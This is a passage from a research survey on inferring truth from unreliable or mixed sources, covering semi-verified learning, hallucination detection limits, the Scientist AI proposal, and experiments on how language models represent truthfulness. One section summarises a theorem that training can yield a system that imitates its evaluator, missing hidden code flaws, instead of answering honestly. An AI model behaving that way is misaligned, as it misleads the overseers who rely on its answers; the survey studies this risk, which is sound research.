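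Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) show in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* that about K log K labels are also enough to match K clusters to K classes when the clusters are only roughly right, as long as the correct class is the most common one in each cluster. For ten equally common clusters where the correct class leads by 80 percentage points, their cautious upper limit is about 1,500 labels for a simple majority vote to reach 95 percent confidence. They also found that a method based on likelihoods did much better than the vote when clusters overlap.

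The clusters may not correspond to reliability at all. In the earlier example of left-wing and right-wing authors, both types were right half the time. If we checked 20 randomly chosen statements by one type, we would expect about ten to be true. Finding exactly ten is about 27,000 times as likely if the type's accuracy is 0.5 as if it is 0.9 or 0.1. Checking statements can therefore reveal that a division of authors has little to do with truth, which no amount of unlabeled text can do.

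A harder problem is that people can usually check only the easier claims, and a type of author that is careful about everyday matters may still be wrong about contested ones. In that case, checking more everyday claims would only make the checker more confident in the wrong type. Checking a handful of contested claims is more useful for learning whom to believe about them than checking thousands of everyday ones.

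### When reliable authors are a minority

So far, each type of author has followed a model with fixed answer probabilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) keeps this assumption only for the reliable authors. A share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything, including data an adversary designed after seeing the good data.

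If α is one half or less, no method can always return one correct answer. The bad half of the data could be an exact copy of the good half, shifted by a large amount, and nothing would show which half is real. List-decodable learning instead returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a small set of verified data, which it can use to choose from the list.

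Their guarantee for estimating an average works as follows. Each data point is a list of d numbers, and the good points vary with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. With at least d/α points, an algorithm can return a list of candidates whose length is proportional to 1/α, and with high probability the best candidate lies within a distance of

C · σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

from the true average, where C is a constant. If at least 51 percent of the data are good, the list needs only one candidate.

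We can apply this to authors by writing each author's answers to d yes/no questions as +1 and −1. If reliable authors are right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their average answer to each question is +0.8 or −0.8, and σ is 0.6. A candidate with the wrong sign on a question is off by at least 0.8 there. If a tenth of the authors are reliable, the best candidate then has at most about 17 · C² wrong answers, however many questions there are. With 10,000 questions and 100,000 authors, that would be a tiny fraction of the answers unless C is large, and the bound would hold even if the other 90,000 authors all repeated one false theory.

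The bound depends on how the reliable authors behave. If half of them share a false belief that affects many answers, σ grows and the bound may become useless. Each author must also answer every question.

The algorithm starts by giving every data point its own estimate and forcing the estimates to stay close together. Bad data that resemble the good data can't move the result far, and the algorithm removes those that would, because they stand out as outliers. The list stays short because each candidate must account for a share α of the data. As Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) explain in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, candidates that are far apart can share hardly any data, so their number is at most proportional to 1/α.

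Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified data points proportional to log m. In this model, a verified point is a new draw from the good distribution, such as the full set of answers from an author known to be reliable. Checked statements can serve the same purpose. If ten candidates disagree on half the questions, checking the answer to a randomly chosen question eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so a few checks are enough. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single verified point is enough for some problems.

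### Improvements to the guarantee

Most authors answer only a few questions. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study this case with n yes/no items and reviewers who each judge r items chosen at random. Good reviewers are wrong with probability p on each item, independently, and the others can behave in any way. A fixed number of checked items is enough to recover almost all the true answers if the share of good reviewers exceeds

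1 / (2 − 2p)ʳ.

If each reviewer judges ten items and good reviewers never err, one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If good reviewers err 10 percent of the time, the threshold is one in 357.

The proof works by ruling out combinations of answers to small sets of items. Suppose r = 2 and the good reviewers make no errors and are more than a quarter of the total. Any two items have four possible pairs of answers, and the true pair appears in more than a quarter of the reviews. At least one other pair must therefore appear in less than a quarter, so we can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of items leaves a limited number of substantially different complete solutions, and we use checked items to choose among them. In the simplest case, the two remaining solutions are "all true" and "all false", and checking one item shows which is correct.

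The number of checks depends on r and on the accuracy required but not on n, so a million items need no more checks than a thousand. The threshold is also the best possible, because at or below it the bad reviewers can arrange their answers so that every combination is equally common and the reviews contain no information.

The method's weakness is that it needs on the order of nʳ reviewers for n items, because every set of r items needs enough reviews. For 1,000 items, that is about a million reviewers at r = 2 and 10³⁰ at r = 10. Each reviewer's items must also be chosen at random, but people choose what to write about. Meister and Valiant mention an earlier method that needs only about as many reviewers as items, though each reviewer has to judge many more items.

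The guarantee also allows for a small share of wrong answers, and those may be the ones that matter. Suppose a false theory agrees with the truth on 99 percent of the items. A random check has a 1 percent chance of hitting an item where they differ, so a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 300 checks. A checker who knows the theory can instead check a claim on which it differs from the alternatives.

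Chen and colleagues improve the accuracy of the list instead. Earlier algorithms left an error that grows as good data become rarer, at least in proportion to √log(1/α). For data from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the new method reduces the error to any chosen ε with a list of about

exp(C · log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, which does not depend on the number of dimensions. They also prove that no method can do this with a much shorter list. The list grows extremely fast as ε shrinks, but picking from it takes only about log L / ε² trusted points, where L is its length. Yes/no answers don't follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the result does not apply directly to the author problem.

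### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a large collection of statements, all of them true, is usually not enough to detect a language model's false statements. Their model has a list of possible worlds, each with a set of true statements. A detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, until every true statement has appeared. It must determine whether a language model ever outputs a false statement, and it succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict is correct and never changes again.

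Detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out which world is the real one, a task computer scientists call language identification in the limit. Results going back to E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 show that this task is impossible for most collections of worlds.

For example, suppose each statement says that a certain dose of a drug is safe, such as 1 milligram, 2 milligrams and so on. Either every dose is safe, or doses are safe only up to some limit. A language model outputs all these statements. The detector first sees the true statement "1 milligram is safe" again and again. If that were the only true statement, the model would be wrong, so the detector must eventually raise an alarm. Then "2 milligrams is safe" appears, and the two statements repeat until the detector raises the alarm again. The same happens for 3, 4 and every higher dose. Every dose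 eventually appears, so the model was right all along, but the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

(Karbasi and colleagues' own example of an impossible case, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, seems to be a mistake. The smallest multiple to appear will eventually be the unknown number itself, which identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on the example.)

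Labeled falsehoods solve the problem for any such list of worlds. The detector only has to watch for a statement that is labeled "false" and that the language model also outputs. If the model outputs any falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear with its label. In the drug example, "11 milligrams is safe" labeled "false" would settle the question. But the proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, which is far more than a few checks. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled falsehoods are necessary.

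This model is very different from a mixture of authors. It provides only true examples, without the unmarked falsehoods that a mixture contains. It has no authors, so nothing connects one statement to another, and its detector must be exactly right about infinitely many statements. In a mixture, multiple statements by the same author can narrow the possibilities to a few solutions, and a few labels are then enough to choose among them. The theorem therefore does not rule out the methods in the earlier sections, though it shows that true examples alone are a weak substitute for them.

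Other researchers have allowed false examples into the stream. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) mentions a 1994 model that limits how densely errors occur, and another that requires every corrupted item to be close to a true one. The density limit could suit a corpus in which falsehoods are rare. The closeness requirement is less helpful for text, since a false sentence may differ from a true one only by the word "not".

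Having only reliable examples is also a problem in a mixture. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) proves that data from a mixture of a known and an unknown distribution determine their shares if the unknown distribution does not itself contain a share of the known one. Unreliable authors who often tell the truth violate this condition, as type U did in the earlier example of mixed documents. So even if we knew exactly what the reliable type R says, we could not determine its share of a document. Checking every statement would not help either, because the possible readings agree on which statements are false and differ only on who wrote the true ones.

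### Who does the checking

Semi-verified learning algorithms recover the views of whichever group supplied the verified data. In Meister and Valiant's motivating example, a market researcher wants to know what students like and hires a few students to rate some products. The method then extracts students' preferences from a mixed set of old ratings. If adherents of a false medical theory did the checking, the same method would extract that theory.

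Even honest and careful checkers cause a problem when the questions become too hard for them. Suppose we want to distinguish a system that gives its best guess about the truth from one that predicts what the checker would say. If the checker is always right about the training questions, both systems give the same answers to them, so checking those answers doesn't change the odds between the two systems, however many we check.

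Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem about training AI systems. In their setting, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and it makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly. In their example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from the labels of a human engineer, who labels simple code perfectly but would miss subtle, deliberately hidden flaws. A system that predicts the engineer's labels does as well as one that predicts correctness until such code appears.

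A stronger result applies if the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn. Every system that remains optimal when circumstances change must then simulate the evaluator, because honest answers would lose reward. Random mistakes do less harm because the system cannot predict them, so honesty may still earn the most reward.

The first theorem shows only that the wrong outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method uses only the system's behavior and does not favor honest systems for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest research into methods that examine a system's internal workings. Honest reporting might also happen to be simpler than simulating an evaluator under some training methods, but that would need evidence.

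Better instruments can also extend what a checker can observe. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Such discoveries help readers judge sources by letting them check answers the sources have already given to hard questions. However, only some questions become checkable this way, often too late for a reader who has to decide now.

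### Separating claims from facts in training data

Another approach is to stop presenting unverified text as fact. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are. Before training, software rewrites each source in one of two forms. Most text becomes a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The plain factual form is only for direct measurements, computed results, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

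A record of a claim is true even when the claim is false, so the system can learn from it without accepting the claim. Whenever a source claims x, the system must include "x is true" among the hidden variables that might explain why the source made the claim. It estimates the probability that x is true, and training adjusts the estimate according to how well it helps explain the data. A user can then ask for that probability instead of the probability that a person would assert x.

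As in the Dawid–Skene model, each claim has a hidden truth value, which a source reports more or less accurately. The system therefore also has a reversed solution, with true and false swapped, on any subject where it has only records of claims unconnected to other evidence. Marking claims as claims prevents the system from treating them as facts, but doesn't identify which ones are true.

Something else has to connect the hidden variables to the world, and the statements in factual form are the most solid connection. They act as checked statements, and they can also test claims that nobody has measured directly. Suppose an experimental result has probability 0.8 if a theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each such result doubles the odds of the theory, and five independent ones multiply them by 32. This works well for subjects close to measurement, such as chemistry, but helps less with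 a politician's motives.

The second connection comes from language, because the same words express a claim and name the hidden variable for its truth. That variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements on many subjects. Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable with some other, hidden meaning would take longer to describe and explain the data less well. They also expect facts to be better explanations than claims, because the world usually causes people's beliefs. For instance, a single fact about a compound can explain what hundreds of chemists wrote about it.

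This is a good argument against reversing everything, since "true" would need one meaning for measured facts and the opposite meaning for the rest. It is weaker against a variable that stands for what well-informed people believe, because that variable would also fit paraphrases and translations and would agree with most measurements. If the consensus is wrong about 1 percent of 10,000 measured facts, truth fits those 100 cases better than consensus does. On a subject with no measurements, the system has to apply the distinction it learned from other subjects, and if it fails to, the data on that subject cannot correct it.

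The same concern applies to the process that decides which records to put in the factual form. The formal model treats those records as certainly true, so a faulty measurement would count as a fact. A hidden variable could also come to mean "what this process would accept as a fact", which is a version of simulating the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The proposed solution is a preference for shorter explanations, because a training method with that preference favors whichever meaning gives the shorter explanation. Whether truth is that meaning is an empirical question.

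Bengio and colleagues present these connections as premises that still need testing, and they have not yet specified an algorithm for rewriting the data. They want the system to report uncertainty or give no answer when the evidence for a hidden variable is weak. They acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, because some of its internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words.

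One proposal is to test whether the system's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes "x" from "someone claimed x". A variable that tracks expert consensus rather than truth could pass all of these tests. A more revealing test would be to withhold measurements that contradicted what most sources believed, then check whether the system gives those results a higher probability than the sources did.

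## Whether next-word training finds the types

During its main training, a language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so better predictions lower the loss. The model receives no checked statements and no instruction to sort authors, but information about an author's type can improve its predictions.

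### Why prediction rewards inferring a type

In the running example, with yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.5, a model that ignores authors always predicts "yes" with probability 0.7. Its average loss is 0.881 bits per answer, where one bit is the loss on a fair coin toss. If the model uses an author's first answer to predict the second, the loss on the second answer falls to 0.856 bits. After many answers by one author, the type is nearly certain and the loss falls to 0.734 bits.

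The model therefore lowers its loss by working out who is writing, but telling authors apart by politics or style helps as much as telling them apart by truthfulness if those differences affect the answers as strongly. The correct solution and the reversed one also have the same loss, because they predict the same probabilities. A model may fail to learn the types even when doing so would lower its loss, so only experiments can show whether training finds them.

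### A hidden truth value worth up to one bit

The artificial corpus in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, makes the reward for inferring truthfulness easy to calculate. Each training example has the form

x y x′ y′,

where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each example has a hidden truth value T, which is "true" with probability ρ. If T is "true", both attributes are correct. If T is "false", the program that writes the corpus picks both attributes at random from the full list. The examples name no author and have no style, so a model can infer T only by comparing the first attribute with what it has learned about the first subject.

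Suppose the list of attributes is very long and the model has memorized the facts. If it ignores T, its best strategy is to give the correct second attribute a probability of ρ and spread the rest over all the others. If it knows T, it can predict the second attribute with certainty in true sequences and spread its probability evenly in false ones. The difference in average loss is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

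which is the binary entropy of ρ. It equals one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even the smaller figure can matter. With 512 attributes and 99 percent true sequences, knowing T reduces the loss on the second attribute from about 0.17 to 0.09 bits. These figures are upper limits, because a random attribute is occasionally the correct one and T is then harder to infer.

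Only frequency distinguishes true attributes from false ones in this corpus. If half the sequences are true, the correct attribute follows its subject about 50 percent of the time, and each wrong attribute follows it about 0.1 percent of the time. Even if only a tenth of the sequences were true, the correct attribute would be more than 50 times as common as any wrong one. The model can pick it out even when most sequences are false, because the errors are spread across many different attributes.

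The saving does not require scattered errors. Suppose the false sequences all followed one false system, which gave each subject a fixed wrong attribute. Inferring T would still save H₂(ρ) bits, because knowing which system a sequence follows would still help the model predict it. If both systems were equally common, nothing in the corpus would show which one was true.

### Memorizing facts before separating truth from falsehood

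Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on this corpus. In the main experiment, the network had one layer and 99 percent of the sequences were true. The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. It then predicted the correct attribute in more than 99 percent of true sequences, but it was just as confident in the correct attribute in false sequences, which usually contained a different one.

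A simple probe could classify sequences as true or false from the activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to use whether the first attribute was correct to predict the second, giving the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was wrong.

The researchers traced how this works in a simplified version of the network. After reading the first pair, the network combines the attribute it has memorized for the subject with the one it sees, giving them opposite signs. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector of activations than if they differ. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies everything else in the short vector, including the prediction of the second attribute. This makes the network more confident in that prediction after a true pair than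 after a false one.

Making false sequences rarer delayed this development but did not prevent it, even when 99.9 percent of sequences were true. With no false sequences, the fully trained network never learned to separate true from false. The researchers' analysis suggests this is because, when every sequence is true, the network can improve its predictions by ignoring the first pair.

The same pattern appeared with simple English statements about real people and places. The researchers joined either two true statements or two false ones and trained small transformers with up to nine layers on the pairs. They trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show whether a network would connect falsehoods about different subjects.

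### Signs of the same pattern in pretrained models

Language models pretrained on ordinary text also react to false context. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements about which languages people speak than after two true ones. A probe on the middle and later layers told true statements from false ones with more than 95 percent accuracy. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false context.

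This is evidence that the model uses the truth of earlier statements, but those statements were all about languages. The model may have inferred only that the text gives wrong languages, which is much narrower than inferring that its author is untruthful.

The researchers also examined copies of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. Each test text contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false.

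| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe's separation of true and false context | Added uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The added uncertainty is the increase in the entropy of the model's prediction. As in the small networks, it kept growing after the model had memorized most of the facts. Unlike in the small networks, the two phases overlapped, which Ravfogel and colleagues suggest is because new facts appear throughout a large model's training. They found no sign that rescaling creates the separation in Pythia, so larger models may represent truth in some other way.

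### The persona hypothesis

Real text contains names, style and other clues to its author. In 2023, Joshi and colleagues proposed that models use such clues to separate truth from falsehood. They observed that no source writes the truth about everything, so a model that learned each source separately would have no general notion of truth. To form one, it would have to group sources that are right about different subjects, such as a health agency and a newspaper, by the features they share. Joshi and colleagues call what unites such a group a persona.

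The persona hypothesis claims that language models infer from the context whether the author is truthful, represent this in their activations, and continue the text accordingly. It also claims that they can do this only if truthful authors have something in common.

The arithmetic experiments test the second claim. Each equation starts with a token that identifies its author, and each operator has two possible meanings. For example, an operator might mean either addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one corpus, two authors usually used the correct meaning of every operator and two usually used the incorrect one. In another, the four authors were truthful about separate sets of operators, so no two resembled each other.

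The researchers trained a small transformer on each corpus, then trained probes to predict from its activations whether its next answer would be truthful. They tested the probes on operators left out of the probes' training. The probes did better when the truthful authors formed a group, whether the corpus had 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. Without such a group, their performance varied more.

In another experiment, the researchers left one of four operators out of some authors' training equations. They then checked which meaning the model predicted those authors would use for that operator.

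| Authors with equations for all four operators | An author truthful on the other three operators | An author untruthful on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Two truthful, one untruthful | Model expects the correct meaning | Model expects the incorrect meaning |
| Three authors, each truthful on a different two operators | Model expects the incorrect meaning | No clear pattern |

In the second row, the model treated the truthful author like the most similar author in its training data, who was wrong about the missing operator. A model can therefore generalize from an author's record to a new subject, but the result depends on how reliability varies among the other authors.

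The experiment is good evidence that next-word training can separate types, but it does not show that training can identify which type is truthful. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call correct, so the opposite choice fits the same equations.

Just before the model answered, its activations contained the results of both the correct and the incorrect meaning. The probes recovered the correct result in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the incorrect one in 79 to 96 percent, far more often than they recovered results of an unrelated operation. This suggests that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. If larger models do the same, a little extra training might change which answer they give without teaching them new facts.

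Joshi and colleagues note several ways the artificial setting is easier than real text. The model sees a token for each author, whereas a reader of web text often has to infer the author. Both meanings of an operator are about equally hard to compute. The truthful authors also agree about nearly everything, unlike real truthful authors.

### Fine-tuning on common misconceptions

Evidence for the first claim comes from Alpaca, an early chatbot based on a model from Meta. Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations for a question predicted better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model infers a truthful or untruthful author from the question. The probe's accuracy was modest, at most about 70 percent, and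 was higher for questions about economics than for those about stereotypes.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on true answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, and another on false answers. They used the remaining 164 questions to test whether the effect carried over to unrelated facts. For instance, knowing whether blood type affects personality does not help in judging whether one day's weather reflects the climate. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

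| Examples used for fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets, did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The gain also appeared when the researchers left whole categories of questions out of the training data, and a fifth of the data produced as large an effect as four fifths. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model already had a truthful persona and that fine-tuning taught it to use that persona everywhere.

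If so, the result is an example of using a few checked statements to choose between types, because people had established which answers were true. It would support the idea that ordinary training separates the types and the labels are used to choose which one to follow.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned what true answers in TruthfulQA look like. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions contain false assumptions and that the right answer is often "no". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a quarter of the true answers in the version it examines begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. A classifier that uses only six features of the answer's wording, such as negations, hedging and length, identifies true answers 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the question.

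Training on this benchmark can teach a language model these features. The audit included a test in which the false answers have the wording typical of true ones. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 27 percent of the time on that test after training on TruthfulQA. When trained instead on 476 of the 790 answer pairs, chosen to remove most of the clues, it was right 45 percent of the time.

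The ordinary question sets do not rule out this explanation, because they would not have taught Alpaca to answer "no". The other set of misconceptions is a better check, but it has only 83 questions, and the rise from 54 to 59 percent is well within the margin of error. The clearer fall to 31 percent after training on false answers suggests that something broader than the wording of TruthfulQA carried over, but that could be a general habit of affirming popular claims. Fine-tuning on the cleaned 476 pairs would help separate these explanations.

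Later work extended the hypothesis from authors to chatbots. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, which holds that training a chatbot selects and refines one assistant persona from the many that the model learned from text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that when a model adopts a persona with the worldview of an earlier time, its internal representation of truth shifts only partway toward the persona's beliefs. The representation therefore depends on the speaker but does not simply stand for whatever the current speaker believes.

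### Learning which sources to learn from

Inferring the author helps a model predict text, but a model might also learn more from some sources than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Separate documents give facts about the person behind the alias as questions and answers, for example that xyz was a queen.

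In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. If a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc would describe someone else. In the second stage, the model saw correct definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a new tag not used in the first stage.

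The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. Treating the tags differently would not have lowered the loss in the second stage, since the model could predict the definitions equally well with any tag. The difference arose because the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source.

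The answers served as the label. They didn't say whether any definition was true, but each alias had several answers, and they consistently described one person. The researchers made the definitions with one tag always name that person and those with the other tag never do so. If the answers had come from a set of false biographies that matched the other tag, the same training would have favored that tag. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend trust from claims it can compare with other text to claims it cannot, but not that it can decide which text deserves trust.

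When the researchers broke the link between tags and accuracy, so that either tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. When the link held in 95 percent of cases, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence about a particular alias. It learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag more readily than correct ones with the unreliable tag. Relying on the tag is sensible if the evidence about an alias is weak, but it means a source with a good record could teach the model falsehoods.

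The model sometimes remembered names better from definitions with the new tag than from those with the reliable tag, which does not fit the idea of trust. The researchers could not explain this. When they combined the two stages, the model remembered names from definitions with the reliable tag better, as expected.

The researchers suggest two mechanisms. The first is that learning a definition with the reliable tag also makes the matching answers more probable. After the first stage, training on such a definition changed the model's parameters in a direction more similar to the change from training on those answers than a definition with the other tag did. The researchers measured this similarity before the model had seen the new definitions, which supports the explanation but does not prove it. The second mechanism is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and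 retrieves only the reliable ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because probes could not detect which tag a definition had when the model answered a question about its alias.

The effect also depended on details that have little to do with reliability. In the direct test of names, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, although much smaller models trained from scratch on an artificial number task showed a weak version of it. It is not known whether the effect occurs in ordinary training, but a web address could act as a tag if the training text includes it.

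Even if a model learns more from reliable sources, it may not favor them when it reads several documents at once. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes recent work that separates the failure to judge a source's reliability correctly from the failure to use a correct judgment. *The SMeL Test* (2025) shows how hard it can be to avoid the second failure. Researchers asked models to summarize two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43 percent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29 percent by GPT-4o and 24 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

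### Random and coherent errors

The experiments so far give the model some way to connect one claim with another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied a simpler case without authors or tags, asking whether training favors the correct solution when a corpus contains one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem.

The main corpus contains 5,000 math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version the errors are random, and in another they follow a coherent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on each version.

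To measure the model's preference, he listed every incorrect solution that the program could have written for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …].

Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that reproduces the corpus frequencies has a share of 50 percent. A higher share means the model favors the correct solution more than its frequency in the corpus would predict.

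| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against the coherent rule | Same, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models favored the correct solution over random errors by nine points. The share at this size was 59.4 percent on a separate corpus where each problem appeared with only one solution. Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution over the coherent rule. The shares slightly below 50 percent arise mostly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

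Small models spread some probability over solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares against random errors do not mean that they favor false solutions. In a related test, the corpus contained no false solutions, so the share should have been 100 percent. The smallest model reached 64 percent and the largest 99.7 percent.

Models also did not usually rank the truth above coherent errors in ordinary text. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text ranked the original paragraph higher in 46 to 49 percent of cases.

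### Why pairwise accuracy overstates the preference

Researchers usually test such preferences by comparing the correct solution with a single incorrect one and counting how often the model ranks the correct one higher. This pairwise accuracy can be high even if the model has no preference for correct solutions. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct, and the model cannot predict which of a problem's 12 possible wrong solutions the corpus contains. If the model only reproduces frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. It then ranks the correct solution higher in every comparison, although the wrong ones together are just as probable.

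The model with 86 million parameters had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4 percent against random errors, 37.4 points above chance. Its share counting all wrong solutions was only nine points above chance. The smaller models had pairwise accuracies of 72 to 89 percent even though their shares were below 50 percent.

The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on this measure to argue that models favor truth because it is easier to compress than a collection of errors. Its main evidence came from corpora that used several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, pairwise accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent, and with ten it reached 90 percent. But the share barely changed with two rules, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, and fell to 38.7 percent with ten. The extra rules had split the probability of the wrong solutions among more alternatives without making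 the correct one more probable.

A second test varied the complexity of a single false rule, which added a number from a table to each product. When the table grew from 1 to 64 numbers, the correct solution's share rose from 56 to 72 percent against the error in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 percent against all the errors the rule could produce. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that more complicated false systems lose more probability, that coherent errors fall below chance, and that models of every size favor the truth. He still regards compression as a possible interpretation, but the experiments do not establish it as the cause.

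The simplest rule in that test, which always added the same number, is an exception to the finding about coherent errors. The correct solution had a share of 55.6 percent at the largest size and more at smaller ones. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. So some coherent errors lose probability, but it is not clear which ones.

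Pairwise accuracy is still useful for judging how a model will behave. A model that answers with the most probable text is right more often when the probability of falsehood is divided among many different errors. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5 percent. A user would notice this difference even if the model favored true answers only because they were more frequent in its training text.

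### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov also tested whether predictability matters when the set of possible errors stays the same. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the corpora differed in how wrong answers were chosen from that set. The table gives results for a model with 474 million parameters on problems outside its training data.

| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
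|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation that the model fails to learn | 54.8% |
| By the sum of the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the sum of the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

When the model could learn the rule that determined the errors in the corpus, the correct answer's share fell from about 55 percent to about 43 percent. The results were similar in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The calculation in the second row is as regular as the others but too hard for the model to learn, so regularity favors a false answer only if the model can predict it.

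The low share does not prove that the model preferred the false system, because the correct answer still had a 65 percent share when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selects. The model may have been less certain of its arithmetic and spread more probability over other wrong answers. The corpora also contained different problems, which could have affected how well each model learned to calculate. The experiment therefore supports a link between predictable errors and a weaker advantage for truth, but not the claim that a model will switch to a false theory once it can learn that theory.

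### What made the truth learnable

These experiments are often relevant to the same question, but each gives the model different information about what is true.

| Experiment | What distinguished the truth | What happens without that difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* | The correct attribute was frequent and the wrong ones scattered | Two equally common systems would be interchangeable |
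| Joshi and colleagues, arithmetic | Nothing in the equations except, in one test, a majority of truthful authors | The model can still group similar authors |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Answers in other documents always matched one source | The model treats both sources alike |
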